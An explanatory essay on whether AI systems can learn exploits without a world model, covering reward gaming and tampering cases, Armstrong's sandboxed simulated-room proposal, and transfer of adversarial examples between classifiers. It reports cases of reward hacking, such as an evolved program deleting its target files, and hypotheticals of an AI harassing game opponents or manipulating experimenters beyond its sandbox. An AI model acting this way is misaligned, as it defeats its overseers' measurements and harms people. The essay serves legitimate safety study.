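# Can an AI exploit what it does not model? Memorized exploits and exploits that generalize

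## What it means to exploit something without a model of it

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. A program scores the system's behaviour and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score rarely matches the designers' intention exactly, and a system can often raise it through an exploit, which is behaviour that uses a flaw or an influence the designers did not intend. Some exploits depend on things the system has no information about, such as the computer that runs its training environment. It is disputed whether such an exploit works only in one setting or can also work in new ones, even though the system has no model of why it works.

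One example comes from a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes one entry, a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm, which generates variants of a network and breeds from those that score well. The network received the board position as input and gave a move as output, in an encoding that allowed squares enormously far from the rest of the play. The evolved network made such a move right away and won many games, because the opponents' programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

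The rules of five-in-a-row don't involve memory, and the network had no input about it. So training can teach a system to use an influence that it has no information about, at least in the ordinary sense of "information". It is less clear how far the habit generalizes. Against a program that kept a plain list of the occupied squares, the distant move would have used up almost no memory and wasted a turn, and the network had no input that distinguished such an opponent from the others. The habit looks like a memorized exploit, a fixed response with nothing in the system that represents why it works.

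### Reward, policies and models

Reinforcement learning is the main form of trial-and-error training for systems that act over many steps. At each step, the agent observes something, acts, and receives a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Training shapes the robot's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the robot has observed so far. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

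The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps apart some quantities that matter a good deal here. The environment has a state $w$, which the agent sees only in part. The agent has an internal state $z$, which it computes from its observations. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and a separate learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ updates them, possibly on a slower time scale:

$$\theta_t = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{t-1}, a_t, z_t, r_t)$$

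where $a_t$ is the latest action and $r_t$ the latest reward. Suppose the five-in-a-row player had learned this way. The opponents' memory belongs to $w$ and never enters $z$. But it affects who wins, so it affects $r$, and $r$ goes into the update of $\theta$. An influence that the agent cannot observe can therefore still shape what the agent does. Evolutionary training has the same opening, with the result of whole games in place of $r$.

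*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between model-based and model-free algorithms. A model-based algorithm first estimates from data how the environment responds to actions and which rewards follow, then plans with that estimate. A model-free algorithm skips the estimate and learns the values of actions, or the policy, directly. A commuter who has learned to turn left at the bakery because that has tended to get her to work on time is like a model-free algorithm. If she had a map, which serves as a model, she could plan a detour when the street closes.

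A model-based planner is not always better than a model-free learner at finding exploits. A planner that knew only the rules of five-in-a-row would predict that the distant move wastes a turn, and would never choose it. If it also knew how its opponents stored the board, it could work out the exploit before playing any games. A model-free learner can find the exploit without knowing the rules or how the board is stored. It only has to make the move once by accident and win.

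"Model-free" describes the training algorithm, though, and the trained system may still contain a model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs much less storage than a full model of the environment would, so a partial model could form inside the policy. A world model is information in an agent that can be used to predict how its actions will affect its environment. It is implicit if it formed during training without anyone building a part of the system to hold it.

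Whether a system has a model tends to show under distribution shift, when the situations it meets differ from those it was trained on. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave a toy example on the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). In the training images, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". Because the face and the word always agree, the rewards don't determine which one the system should follow. Once the system can change the text, it writes "happy" on unsmiling faces.

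*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* retells a similar experiment, in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had happened to present food and poison in strict alternation, and the successful networks ignored the objects and used their most recent reward to alternate between eating and refusing. This is a heuristic policy, a set of learned rules that map situations to actions without predicting the consequences of those actions. It worked perfectly as long as food and poison alternated, and the experimenters eliminated it by shuffling the order.

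An exploit learned in a simulation can also fail outside it. Dharna and colleagues recount work by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained a small controller inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. In some runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball. Nothing in the real game lets a player's movement do this, and Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such policies look good in the learned model but fail in the actual environment. The exploit did not transfer, meaning that it did not work outside the setting in which it was learned.

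### Armstrong's simulated room

Whether exploits transfer out of a simulation matters for a safety proposal that Armstrong made in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*. He imagined an extremely detailed model of a sealed room containing a simulated human with advanced cancer, supplies for a month, and equipment such as programmable surgical tools and apparatus for mixing chemicals. The AI sends commands into the room through fixed channels and has preferences only about what happens there. Armstrong expected it to begin by killing the patient, exploiting some hole in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". The designers would then tighten the definition and run the simulation again. After a few rounds, they would study how the AI had cured the patient and try to adapt the method to real patients.

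The AI in this scheme has a sandboxed goal, one that concerns only events inside a closed setting. It has no reason to trick the people who read its output, because nothing they do counts towards the goal. Armstrong acknowledged that the model would have to be nearly perfect, which for the patient means at least an emulation of a whole human brain. He also thought it unsafe to check that an AI behaves well in the room and then give it power outside, because the room differs too much from the outside world to serve as a test.

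The room and the AI still both run on a physical computer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he is not part of, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Armstrong's AI reasons about its room the way Alexei reasons about his game, but the machine that does the reasoning is part of the physical world, as Emmy is part of hers.

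If an AI's goal lies inside the room and it knows nothing of the outside, whether anything leads it to act on the outside depends a lot on where the AI came from. A pure planner with a fixed model of the room ranks actions by their predicted results in the room. The computer appears in none of these predictions, so the planner never picks an action for its effect on the computer, though its actions may affect the computer by accident.

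The case is different if engineers produced the AI by running the room over and over and reinforcing whatever scored well, because those scores come from a real machine. They can carry an outside dependency, which is a causal influence from beyond the sandbox on what happens inside it or on the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes the case of an engineer named Feldt, who in 1997 evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately found software that produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, which corresponds to nothing in the mechanics of landing, and the simulator graded a crushing force as a perfectly gentle landing.

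In a program-repair experiment from the same collection, an evolved program exploited something outside the simulated task. The fitness function compared each program's output with target files on disk. One program deleted those files, after which it and every other program received perfect scores.

Both cases are reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the specification of the reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Deleting the files fits the description of tampering. An agent could also tamper with the machine register that holds the reward signal, and in Armstrong's scheme that register would be outside the room.

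Armstrong saw some of this. He warned that large-scale search is still unsafe in the virtual setting, and so is evolving the AI by a fitness function that tracks human approval (a commenter under his post pressed the wider worry that any causal influence of reality on the model brings reality into the AI's motivation). In a follow-up of March 2016, *virtual models of virtual ais in virtual worlds*, he worked out what outside interference would look like from within. The AI entertains two hypotheses about its virtual world. Under $H_1$ its model of that world is entirely correct; under $H_2$ random bits sometimes flip. Only a fault in the running of the program could flip a bit at random, so $H_2$ amounts to the real world disturbing the virtual one. The AI then maximizes

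$$u^* = \gamma^{T_B}\big((u \mid H_1) + (2 \mid H_2)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the AI's score on the task, between 0 and 1, $T_B$ is the time at which it presses a button that shuts it down, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1. Under $H_1$, the AI does best by completing the task and then pressing the button. Under $H_2$, it gets 2 regardless of its score, discounted for each step it waits, so it does best by pressing immediately. If it considers $H_2$ likely enough, it shuts itself down.

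### Three readings of "representing the outside world"

The AI in the follow-up has no model of the computer, its power supply or its engineers. But it does have one number, the probability of $H_2$, that rises when the outside world interferes, and this number affects what the AI does. Whether the AI therefore represents the outside world depends on what "represent" means.

On the strictest reading, a representation is an explicit simulation, in which some part of the agent computes what a possible action would cause outside. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes simulation as building a model of a system and experimenting on the model. An agent that can simulate the outside can compare the effects there of actions it has never tried, which the AI with its two hypotheses cannot do.

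On a looser reading, a model is any internal variable that tracks something outside the system and drives its behaviour. The probability of $H_2$ qualifies. So does a step counter that evolved in an experiment by Grabowski and colleagues, another case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Their digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it, but had no sensor for the trail's end. The experimenters expected every organism to overshoot by one step, but one run of evolution produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The counter stands in for the location of the trail's end, which the organism could not sense. But the organism stops after a fixed number of steps, so on a longer trail it would presumably stop too soon.

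The loosest reading counts as a model any information that an observer could recover from the policy. Someone who knew the rules of five-in-a-row and that the network kept winning with a distant opening move could infer that its opponents handled distant squares badly. Zhu similarly remarks that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

Whether an AI can exploit something without representing it depends on what "representation" means. If it means simulation, exploits without it are easy to find, and the five-in-a-row player is very probably an example. If it means whatever an observer could recover, nearly every exploit that training has reinforced comes with a representation, because the policy's success is evidence about the environment. The claim that exploitation requires representation is then true but almost uninformative. If it means an internal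 variable that tracks the outside influence, the most remains to be found out, because someone has to find that variable in a particular system and check that changing it changes the behaviour. A world model must also yield predictions for different actions, but it does not have to be a purpose-built simulator.

### What does the finding

The verb "find" also needs care, because a training process and a trained agent can both find an exploit, but in different ways. Jakob Foerster described a clear case to Dharna and colleagues. He and his co-workers were training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, and the training seemed to be working. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the training software commanded the units. Outside it, the game's built-in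 AI, a fairly competent fighter, took over.

The training process found this exploit by trying many behaviours and strengthening the ones that earned reward. Once trained, the agents could leave in each battle without having to discover the exploit again. Samvelyan and colleagues, who published the environment, changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. Agents that had only learned to leave would then need more training to learn a different behaviour.

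A trained agent can also search for solutions itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that optimization in practice often finds something that can itself search for solutions, rather than only a solution. Such an agent might discover an exploit within a single trial. If it has a memory that lasts through the trial, it could try things and repeat what works. Or it could predict what an untried action would do and choose the action for that reason, which is model-based exploitation.

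The difference matters a lot for Armstrong's room. If only training can find an exploit, the agent must first stumble on it during training and be rewarded for it, and the outside dependency behind the exploit must be present then. An agent that finds exploits by prediction could use a weakness of the computer the first time it mattered.

One view is that an exploit learned without a model works only in the setting where it was learned, so a system must represent the outside world to exploit it dangerously in new circumstances. Another is that simple learned habits can make exploits work well beyond that setting without a model. A third is that a system that generalizes widely will have acquired a world model in the process, however its designers trained it.

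## The case that exploits learned without a model stay narrow

The view that a model-free exploit works only where the system learned it rests on how reinforcement operates, together with a claim about what dangerous acts are like. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Reinforcement strengthens only behaviour that the system has actually produced.
2. That behaviour earned its reward under particular conditions, such as opponents that stored the whole board in memory.
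3. The stored habit contains no information about which of those conditions mattered.
4. So if a condition that mattered changes, the system goes on behaving as before and the exploit stops working.
5. A dangerous act on the outside world is usually new, and it has to work the first time.
6. Training cannot have reinforced an act that the system has never performed, so the system has to choose it by predicting its effects.
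7. Therefore a system needs a model of the outside world to exploit that world dangerously in new circumstances.

Someone can accept that habits are brittle and still doubt that dangerous acts are usually new, because a system could do harm by repeating a brittle habit in the same setting where it learned the habit.

The claim about brittleness is also weaker than it may sound, because a habit breaks only when a condition it depended on changes. The five-in-a-row network would have kept winning against opponents that chose their moves by a completely different method, as long as they still stored the board in the same way. Reinforcement responds only to what the system did, but it changes parameters that also affect what the system does in similar situations. The premises therefore allow that a habit can work in some new situations, and how far it extends is an empirical question.

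### An exploit with six steps

Suppose an exploit needs six correct actions in a row, with ten options at each step, and the agent finds out only at the end whether the sequence worked. Only one of the $10^6$ possible sequences is right, so blind search finds it about once in a million tries. During training, the agent eventually finds it by chance and memorizes it.

Now suppose the designers alter the environment so that one of the six correct actions is different. Replaying the stored sequence fails every time. But there are only $6 \times 9 = 54$ sequences that differ from the stored one in a single step, so an agent that tries all of these will have the exploit back within 54 tries. More generally, the number of sequences that differ from the stored one in exactly $k$ steps is

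$$\binom{6}{k}\,9^k$$

which grows very quickly with $k$. The table gives the largest number of tries an agent could need after the old sequence has failed, if it doesn't know how many steps have changed and tries the smallest variations first. The last column is for an agent that gets a signal after each correct step. It can keep the steps that still work and go through the nine alternatives wherever the signal stops.

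| Steps changed | Most tries, result known only at the end | Most tries, signal after each correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 9 |
| 2 | 1,269 | 18 |
| 3 | 15,849 | 27 |
| 4 | 114,264 | 36 |
| 5 | 468,558 | 45 |
| 6 | 999,999 | 54 |

If all six steps change and the agent gets no signal along the way, it must search a million sequences again, and having learned the earlier exploit doesn't help. With the signal, even an agent that starts from scratch needs at most 60 tries, ten for each step. So how brittle an exploit is depends on how much changes and how much feedback the agent gets afterwards. A designer who blocks an exploit by changing one step and lets training continue may well see the agent relearn it after a few dozen episodes.

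The table assumes an agent that varies its old sequence systematically. Many trained policies vary at random around their habit instead, and then a strong habit can make a distant exploit harder to find than complete ignorance would. Say the policy takes the stored action 95% of the time at each step and spreads the other 5% evenly over the nine alternatives, so that each alternative has a chance of 1 in 180. The policy then hits the right one-step variation about once in 230 tries, and the right two-step variation about once in 40,000. If all six steps have changed, its chance is $1/180^6$, or about one in 34 trillion, against one in a million for an agent that picks actions at random. (Repeated failure would normally weaken the habit over time, so the real figure would improve as training went on.)

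An agent with a world model can search by computation instead of by acting. If it can correctly predict whether a sequence will work, it could check all million sequences in about 17 minutes at a thousand predictions per second, and then act once. In the worst case it still checks nearly a million sequences that fail, but it tries none of them in the world. The model must be right about the steps that changed, because an agent whose model still describes the old environment would pick the old sequence and fail just like the agent with the habit.

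### Habits outside the conditions that formed them

There is a similar debate about how training shapes an agent's goals. The online essay *in defense of wrapper minds* argues that strong training in varied environments pushes agents towards becoming "wrapper-minds", agents in which one fixed goal directs everything else. Critics in the comments reply that training has less control than this suggests, because it can only respond to behaviour that the agent happens to produce.

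One critic gives a more realistic version of the one-in-34-trillion problem, using MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. Suppose MuZero plays chess well, and its trainers start giving it a reward of 1 whenever it sends its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns, and 0 otherwise. MuZero has learned to keep its king safe, so its practice games never contain the rewarded move, and the new reward has no effect.

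MuZero has a model, but its model contains no information about the new reward, so it doesn't help here, just as the rules of five-in-a-row alone wouldn't help a planner find the memory exploit.

Another comment in *in defense of wrapper minds* describes what a stored habit might look like inside a network. One part of the network becomes active when a circle is in view, and the network has learned to raise the probability of moving right whenever that part is active. If moving right near circles tends to earn reward during training, the updates will keep this rule. The network can follow the rule without using any representation of the reward.

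The same discussion includes an example closer to an exploit, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a boat can collect points by circling in a lagoon without finishing the race. A commenter imagines a learned circuit that steers left whenever the boat is in the lagoon. Steering left moves the boat in a circle, which keeps it in the lagoon and triggers the circuit again. This works because of the lagoon's size and the position of the scoring targets, but the circuit holds no information about either. If someone moved the targets, the boat would presumably keep circling and score nothing, at least until further training changed the circuit.

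It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a rule like this. A boat that circles because of the lagoon looks the same as one that tracks the targets until somebody moves the targets. As with Armstrong's labelled faces, training leaves open what the system will do in new situations, and one critic in the discussion concludes that predicting this takes a further argument about the agent's internal structure or which solutions training tends to favour. The critic was objecting to the claim that a trained agent would pursue the reward everywhere, but the point applies equally to the claim that an exploit will stay narrow.

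The discussion also contains an argument that stored habits must eventually run out. Imagine training environments so varied that the heuristics for all of them can't fit into the agent's limited memory. The agent would then need to work out new heuristics as it went along. The six-step exploit gives a sense of the scale. If each of the million possible sequences were the correct one in some environment, an agent that stored a separate sequence for every environment would need six million entries, besides some way of recognizing which environment it was in. A compact procedure for deriving the sequence from what the agent can see would take far less space, if such a procedure exists. (Whether it would have to contain a world model is a further question, and the one on which the theorems about generalization bear.)

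A critic largely accepts this, but adds that a simple heuristic can help even in an unfamiliar situation, such as a habit of thinking about how to get back to a familiar one. An agent with that habit might use an old exploit in a new place by first recreating the conditions it needs. The boat, for instance, might find its way back to a lagoon. Stored exploits would then work in quite a few more situations, though finding the way back may itself take some prediction.

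### Acts that have to work the first time

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on what he calls brain-like AI, offers the most useful discussion of the step from brittle habits to dangerous acts. He is interested in reinforcement learning that would produce agents much more capable than today's. One ability he has in mind is carrying out a plan, such as a moon landing or a prison escape, successfully on the first try in conditions unlike any the agent has met before. He thinks agents would be able to do this because they understand the world and make long-term plans.

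A prison escape shows why the first try matters. A prisoner who gets caught can't try the nearest 54 variations, because the guards will search the cell and probably change the locks. In the six-step example, if one step has changed and the agent has a single attempt, replaying the old sequence is certain to fail and a random one-step variation works one time in 54. The quick repair in the first row of the table works only if the agent can fail repeatedly, which an agent with a good model doesn't need to do.

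Byrnes also gives a reason to limit the argument, assuming an agent that keeps learning while it acts. This is common in reinforcement learning and less so in language models. When such an agent does something unfamiliar, the feedback makes it familiar, so the agent should spend little time in situations it hasn't been trained on. He makes exceptions for actions the agent can't undo and states it deliberately avoids. A prison escape is an example of the first, and the chess program with its protected king is an example of the second. For an agent that keeps learning, ordinary brittleness is therefore mostly temporary, and the case for narrowness has to rest on acts that leave no chance to learn from failure.

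An agent doesn't always need to predict the result of an act it has never tried. A commenter who disagrees with Byrnes asks him to imagine an environment in which any mistake kills the agent. Reinforcement learning within the agent's lifetime is then impossible, yet humans cope with many such dangers. The commenter argues that evolution did the learning, since it continues after any one creature dies. Byrnes agrees in part. Falls killed many of our ancestors, so we evolved a fear of heights, and each person then learns flexible ways of staying away from cliffs. Vomiting is another example, since nobody learns how and when to do it by trial and error.

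Something similar can happen in AI training. A simulator restarts after every fatal mistake, so an AI could succeed on its first real attempt at something because thousands of earlier versions had failed at it in training. A first attempt in the real world therefore supports the argument only if the act is new to the whole training process or depends on conditions that no training environment reproduced.

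### The dispute under Armstrong's proposal

The comments under *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* contain an early version of the disagreement, about an AI whose goal concerns only a simulated room. One commenter suggests that the AI will work out that people in the real world keep giving its patients cancer, and will take over the real world to make them stop. The reply is that the designers should define the AI's motivation entirely in terms of the model and reset the AI after each episode. A critic answers that this won't help, because the AI's motivation includes reality as long as reality causally influences the model.

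The critic's example is an AI that plays an online shooting game and whose only goal is to win. "If it realizes it can", it will find out who the other players are, break into secure systems if necessary, and use the in-game chat to upset them with embarrassing facts about their childhoods. It might also get armed police sent to their homes.

Nearly every step of this plan requires knowledge of the outside world. The AI has to represent that its opponents are people, that people have relatives and keep photographs, and that an upset player plays worse. It would not find a message that works by typing at random, since there are about $10^{143}$ possible messages of 100 letters and spaces. By writing "if it realizes it can", the critic grants the narrow view's claim that serious exploitation of the outside begins once the AI has learned that the outside exists and how it affects the game. The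 critic's general claim that causal influence is enough goes well beyond the example.

A player that influences its opponents without realizing it could still learn a crude exploit. Suppose a model-free player can choose among a thousand ready-made chat messages, and one of them happens to make opponents laugh and miss. Training would reinforce sending that message, even though the player has no information about people or jokes. The influence would be real, but it would probably fail against opponents who had turned off the chat or who spoke another language.

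Knowing that an exploit exists may not be enough for an agent to use it, either. Byrnes considers an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, and that understands how the wire behind the button works. He expects the agent to want the button pressed, and to seize control of it if it can. But he doesn't think the agent will necessarily want to open the wall and short the wire, because it judges that plan by what it values now, which is the button. If it did short the wire, the reward would change its values and it would want to do so again. His opponent thinks this is very fragile, and expects a slightly smarter agent to shift its attention from the button to the wire. If Byrnes is right, an agent needs both knowledge of the outside and a goal that the exploit serves before it will use a new exploit, and Armstrong designed his sandboxed goal to remove the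 second.

A defender of Armstrong's proposal argues instead that everything depends on how the AI works. An AI usually infers its world model from data, but here the designers supply the model and it is "set in stone". The AI only plans, searching for actions that achieve a goal within the model. The room is one very large mathematical problem, like factoring a number or finding the shortest path through a maze. Such an AI doesn't believe in the real world, so it has nothing outside the model to act on.

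The defender seems right about that kind of AI, since a planner with a fixed model of the room never picks an action for its effect on anything outside it. But the reply does not cover an AI produced by trial and error in the room, because its scores come from a real machine and can depend on things outside. The defender more or less concedes this gap, saying that whether anyone can build an AI that never tries to infer its own world model is "another problem".

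The objections that follow tend to emphasize how the one design that the defender's argument protects, a planner with a fixed model, differs from others. One commenter complains that such a planner is too limited to be worth building, and that anyone able to model the problem so completely could use an evolutionary algorithm and get results nearly as good. But an evolutionary algorithm selects on recorded scores, so the defender's argument doesn't protect it. Another commenter notes that an AI that learns will form its own models of the room, and that the designers would need a proof that none of these models ever contains more than the room. This commenter says that a program that searches through the possible histories of the room would be fine, but that it would not be a self-improving AI.

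Another proposal would make the planner more useful by pausing the simulation whenever it reaches poorly understood science, running the experiment in a real laboratory, and feeding the result back in. The AI could then discover things its designers didn't know. This would also deliberately link the room to the outside world, because the laboratory results would help determine what happens in the room, and the AI's actions there would help determine which experiments people ran.

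In *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!*, Armstrong worries about what the model contains. The more closely the virtual world resembles the real one, he warns, the more likely the AI is to come up with something there that would be dangerous in reality, or even dangerous for people to look at. He would prefer the simulated patient to be obedient and dumb, partly so that the AI has no need to manipulate the patient by methods that might also work on the experimenters. An AI with an accurate model of one human brain has a lot of information about other human brains, whether or not it has any goal concerning them. A method it found for manipulating the patient could work on the people reading its output, even though it had never represented them.

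## The case that exploits can spread without a model

On the opposing view, a learned habit can work outside the setting that produced it, even if it holds no information about why it works. In cases like Armstrong's simulated patient, for example, a method of manipulation could carry over to people the AI had never represented. An exploit works wherever the conditions it relies on are present, and those conditions may be very common.

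Much of the inspiration comes from biology. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, takes his title from a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, making a perfect machine doesn't require knowing how to make it. Dennett, a philosopher, accepts this description but rejects the critic's outrage. One of his examples is an exploit by the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so leaves more food for itself. The routine works in one nest after another, even though the chick has "no Need to Know" the good reason for it and natural selection doesn't represent that reason either.

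Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the related argument that robots can act without first building a model of their surroundings. Mobile robots of the 1960s and 1970s typically sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route in the model and then moved. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) criticizes these robots as excruciatingly slow, even in rooms that engineers had arranged to suit them. One of them, the CART at Stanford, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of separate parts that each produce one kind of activity, connect directly to perception and action, and communicate little with each other. These robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings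 has little need to remember them.

Brooks's argument is narrower than the titles suggest. He denied that competent agents need *complete* models of their environment, and he emphasized that most of what people do each day is routine. A prison escape isn't routine, so someone could agree with him about routine activity and still think that an escape requires a model.

### One key for many locks

Suppose a lock takes a key with six cuts, each at one of ten depths. That allows a million possible keys, the same as the number of possible sequences in the six-step exploit. Someone picks a door and tries keys until one turns. If every lock of that make takes the same key, and 300 of the town's 1,000 doors have one, the key opens 300 doors. The person doesn't have to understand any of the locks, or even know that locks come in makes.

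As defenders of the narrow view would point out, the key opens only doors that share the flaw. But it had never been tried on 299 of those doors, so an exploit without a model doesn't have to stay where it was learned.

The reply is stronger when failure has serious consequences. A burglar who tries the key on random doors, and goes to jail the first time it doesn't turn, opens about 0.43 doors on average. If he could recognize the make, he could open all 300 without a failure, but he wouldn't need a model of locks for that, either. If the manufacturer stamps a lion on each lock, the rule "use the key where there is a lion" is enough.

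### Pictures that fool more than one network

Image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck", provide the best-studied example of a shared flaw. An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, and a network that had classified it correctly now gets it wrong. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. To make one that a classifier $C$ will assign to a chosen wrong class $t$, the attacker looks for

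$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $L_C$ measures how far the classifier is from answering $t$. In practice the attacker computes how each pixel affects $L_C$ and adjusts all the pixels a little, many times over. The same altered picture often fools other networks too, including ones with a different architecture and separate training data.

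The classic explanation is now seven years old. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

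$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features predict the class well, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use these fragile features along with robust ones. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. When they do, an attack that reverses those features in one network will also reverse them in the others.

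In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took small pictures in ten classes, altered each one so that a standard network would assign it to a wrong class, and then gave it the wrong class as its label. To a person, a picture labelled "cat" might look like an ordinary photograph of a dog. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong classes at random. It got 43.7% right when they had given every picture in a class the same wrong label, although everything a person could see in those training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would score 10%, and ordinary training scores 95.3%. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

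To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures made with one source network. The more an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often attacks on the source network tended to fool it. They also mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn to classify well from them. So an adversarial example can exploit either a quirk of one network or something that many networks have learned.

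How well does this fit the lock example? The finished picture is a fixed trick, and it works on networks that the attacker never examined. However, the usual method of finding it requires full access to the source network, and the attacker uses that network to predict the effect of each change. Because the source resembles the targets, it serves as a model of them. Adversarial pictures are therefore good evidence that a fixed trick can spread, and much weaker evidence that a system without a model would find such a trick in the first place. (Blind variation could presumably find some of them, but with many more tries.)

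### What later work changed

Later research confirmed that networks share flaws and revised the explanation for them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, and uses this overlap to make targeted attacks that transfer well between networks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a larger correction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only networks that learn from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture. They scored each kind of feature by how well a network did with it relative to ordinary pictures, taking the worst result across the four methods. On the same ten-class pictures, robust features scored 0.791 and fragile ones 0.307. Whether attacks transferred depended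 more on the learning method than on the architecture. They transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

Two more recent papers look for the flaw inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments with toy models and a standard image classifier, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so that the directions standing for different concepts overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work out the consequences. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is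 the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the input activates it, then the network's reading of concept $j$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the network's internal state. The sum is interference from the other concepts. It stays small on natural inputs, because few concepts are active at once. An attacker can activate a combination that never occurs naturally, and many small overlaps then add up to a wrong answer.

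The best attack depends only on the overlaps $\mathbf{v}_i^\top\mathbf{v}_j$, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Attacks should therefore transfer between two networks whose directions differ only by such a rotation.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. They trained the networks from different random starting points and checked whether attacks made for one network worked on another, using 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. When the parts of the input varied independently, the networks arranged their directions arbitrarily and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations ran through all the classes, it led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.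 In networks with as many dimensions as classes, where the directions didn't have to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The percentages come from toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues found that realistic image classifiers trained from different starting points also develop similar overlaps, and that attacks follow those overlaps. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for the vulnerability. They still describe transfer as "incompletely understood" in the version they presented at a 2026 machine learning conference.

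The 5% result supports the narrow view's reply, since even networks with the same design and task shared almost no flaws. But the 98% result came from the same kind of network, and the attacker didn't have to know that the data had changed. How widely a fixed trick works depends on how similar its targets are, so systems trained on similar data by similar methods will probably share flaws. An attack on one Go program, for example, also won some games against others.

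### Training in many settings

The person who cut the key was lucky to start with a common lock. Training in many different settings can make this less a matter of luck. Suppose one trick earns 10 points in a single setting, thanks to some accident there, and nothing anywhere else. Another earns 2 points in each of 20 settings. A system that trains only in the lucky setting will learn the first trick. If it trains in all 20, the first trick averages half a point and the second averages 2, so training favours the trick that relies on something the settings have in common. Nothing in the system has to represent what that is. (A system that could recognize the odd setting would do better still by keeping both tricks, for an average of 2.4.)

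Image classifiers provide an example of this as well. A classifier that relies on fragile features is itself raising its score by a route its designers didn't intend. In adversarial training, the designers show it the most damaging permitted alteration of each picture, so they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

instead of the ordinary error. Features that a change in $\Delta$ can reverse no longer help, and the network learns to rely on others.

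Proponents of the narrow view reply that the resulting habit generalizes only as far as the variety in training allows. Some evidence supports this. Ilyas and colleagues built a set of pictures that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used, and found that ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier. But when Li and colleagues used a stronger attack to test networks trained on similar sets, they found only limited robustness, and almost none in networks that had learned from the sets without labels.

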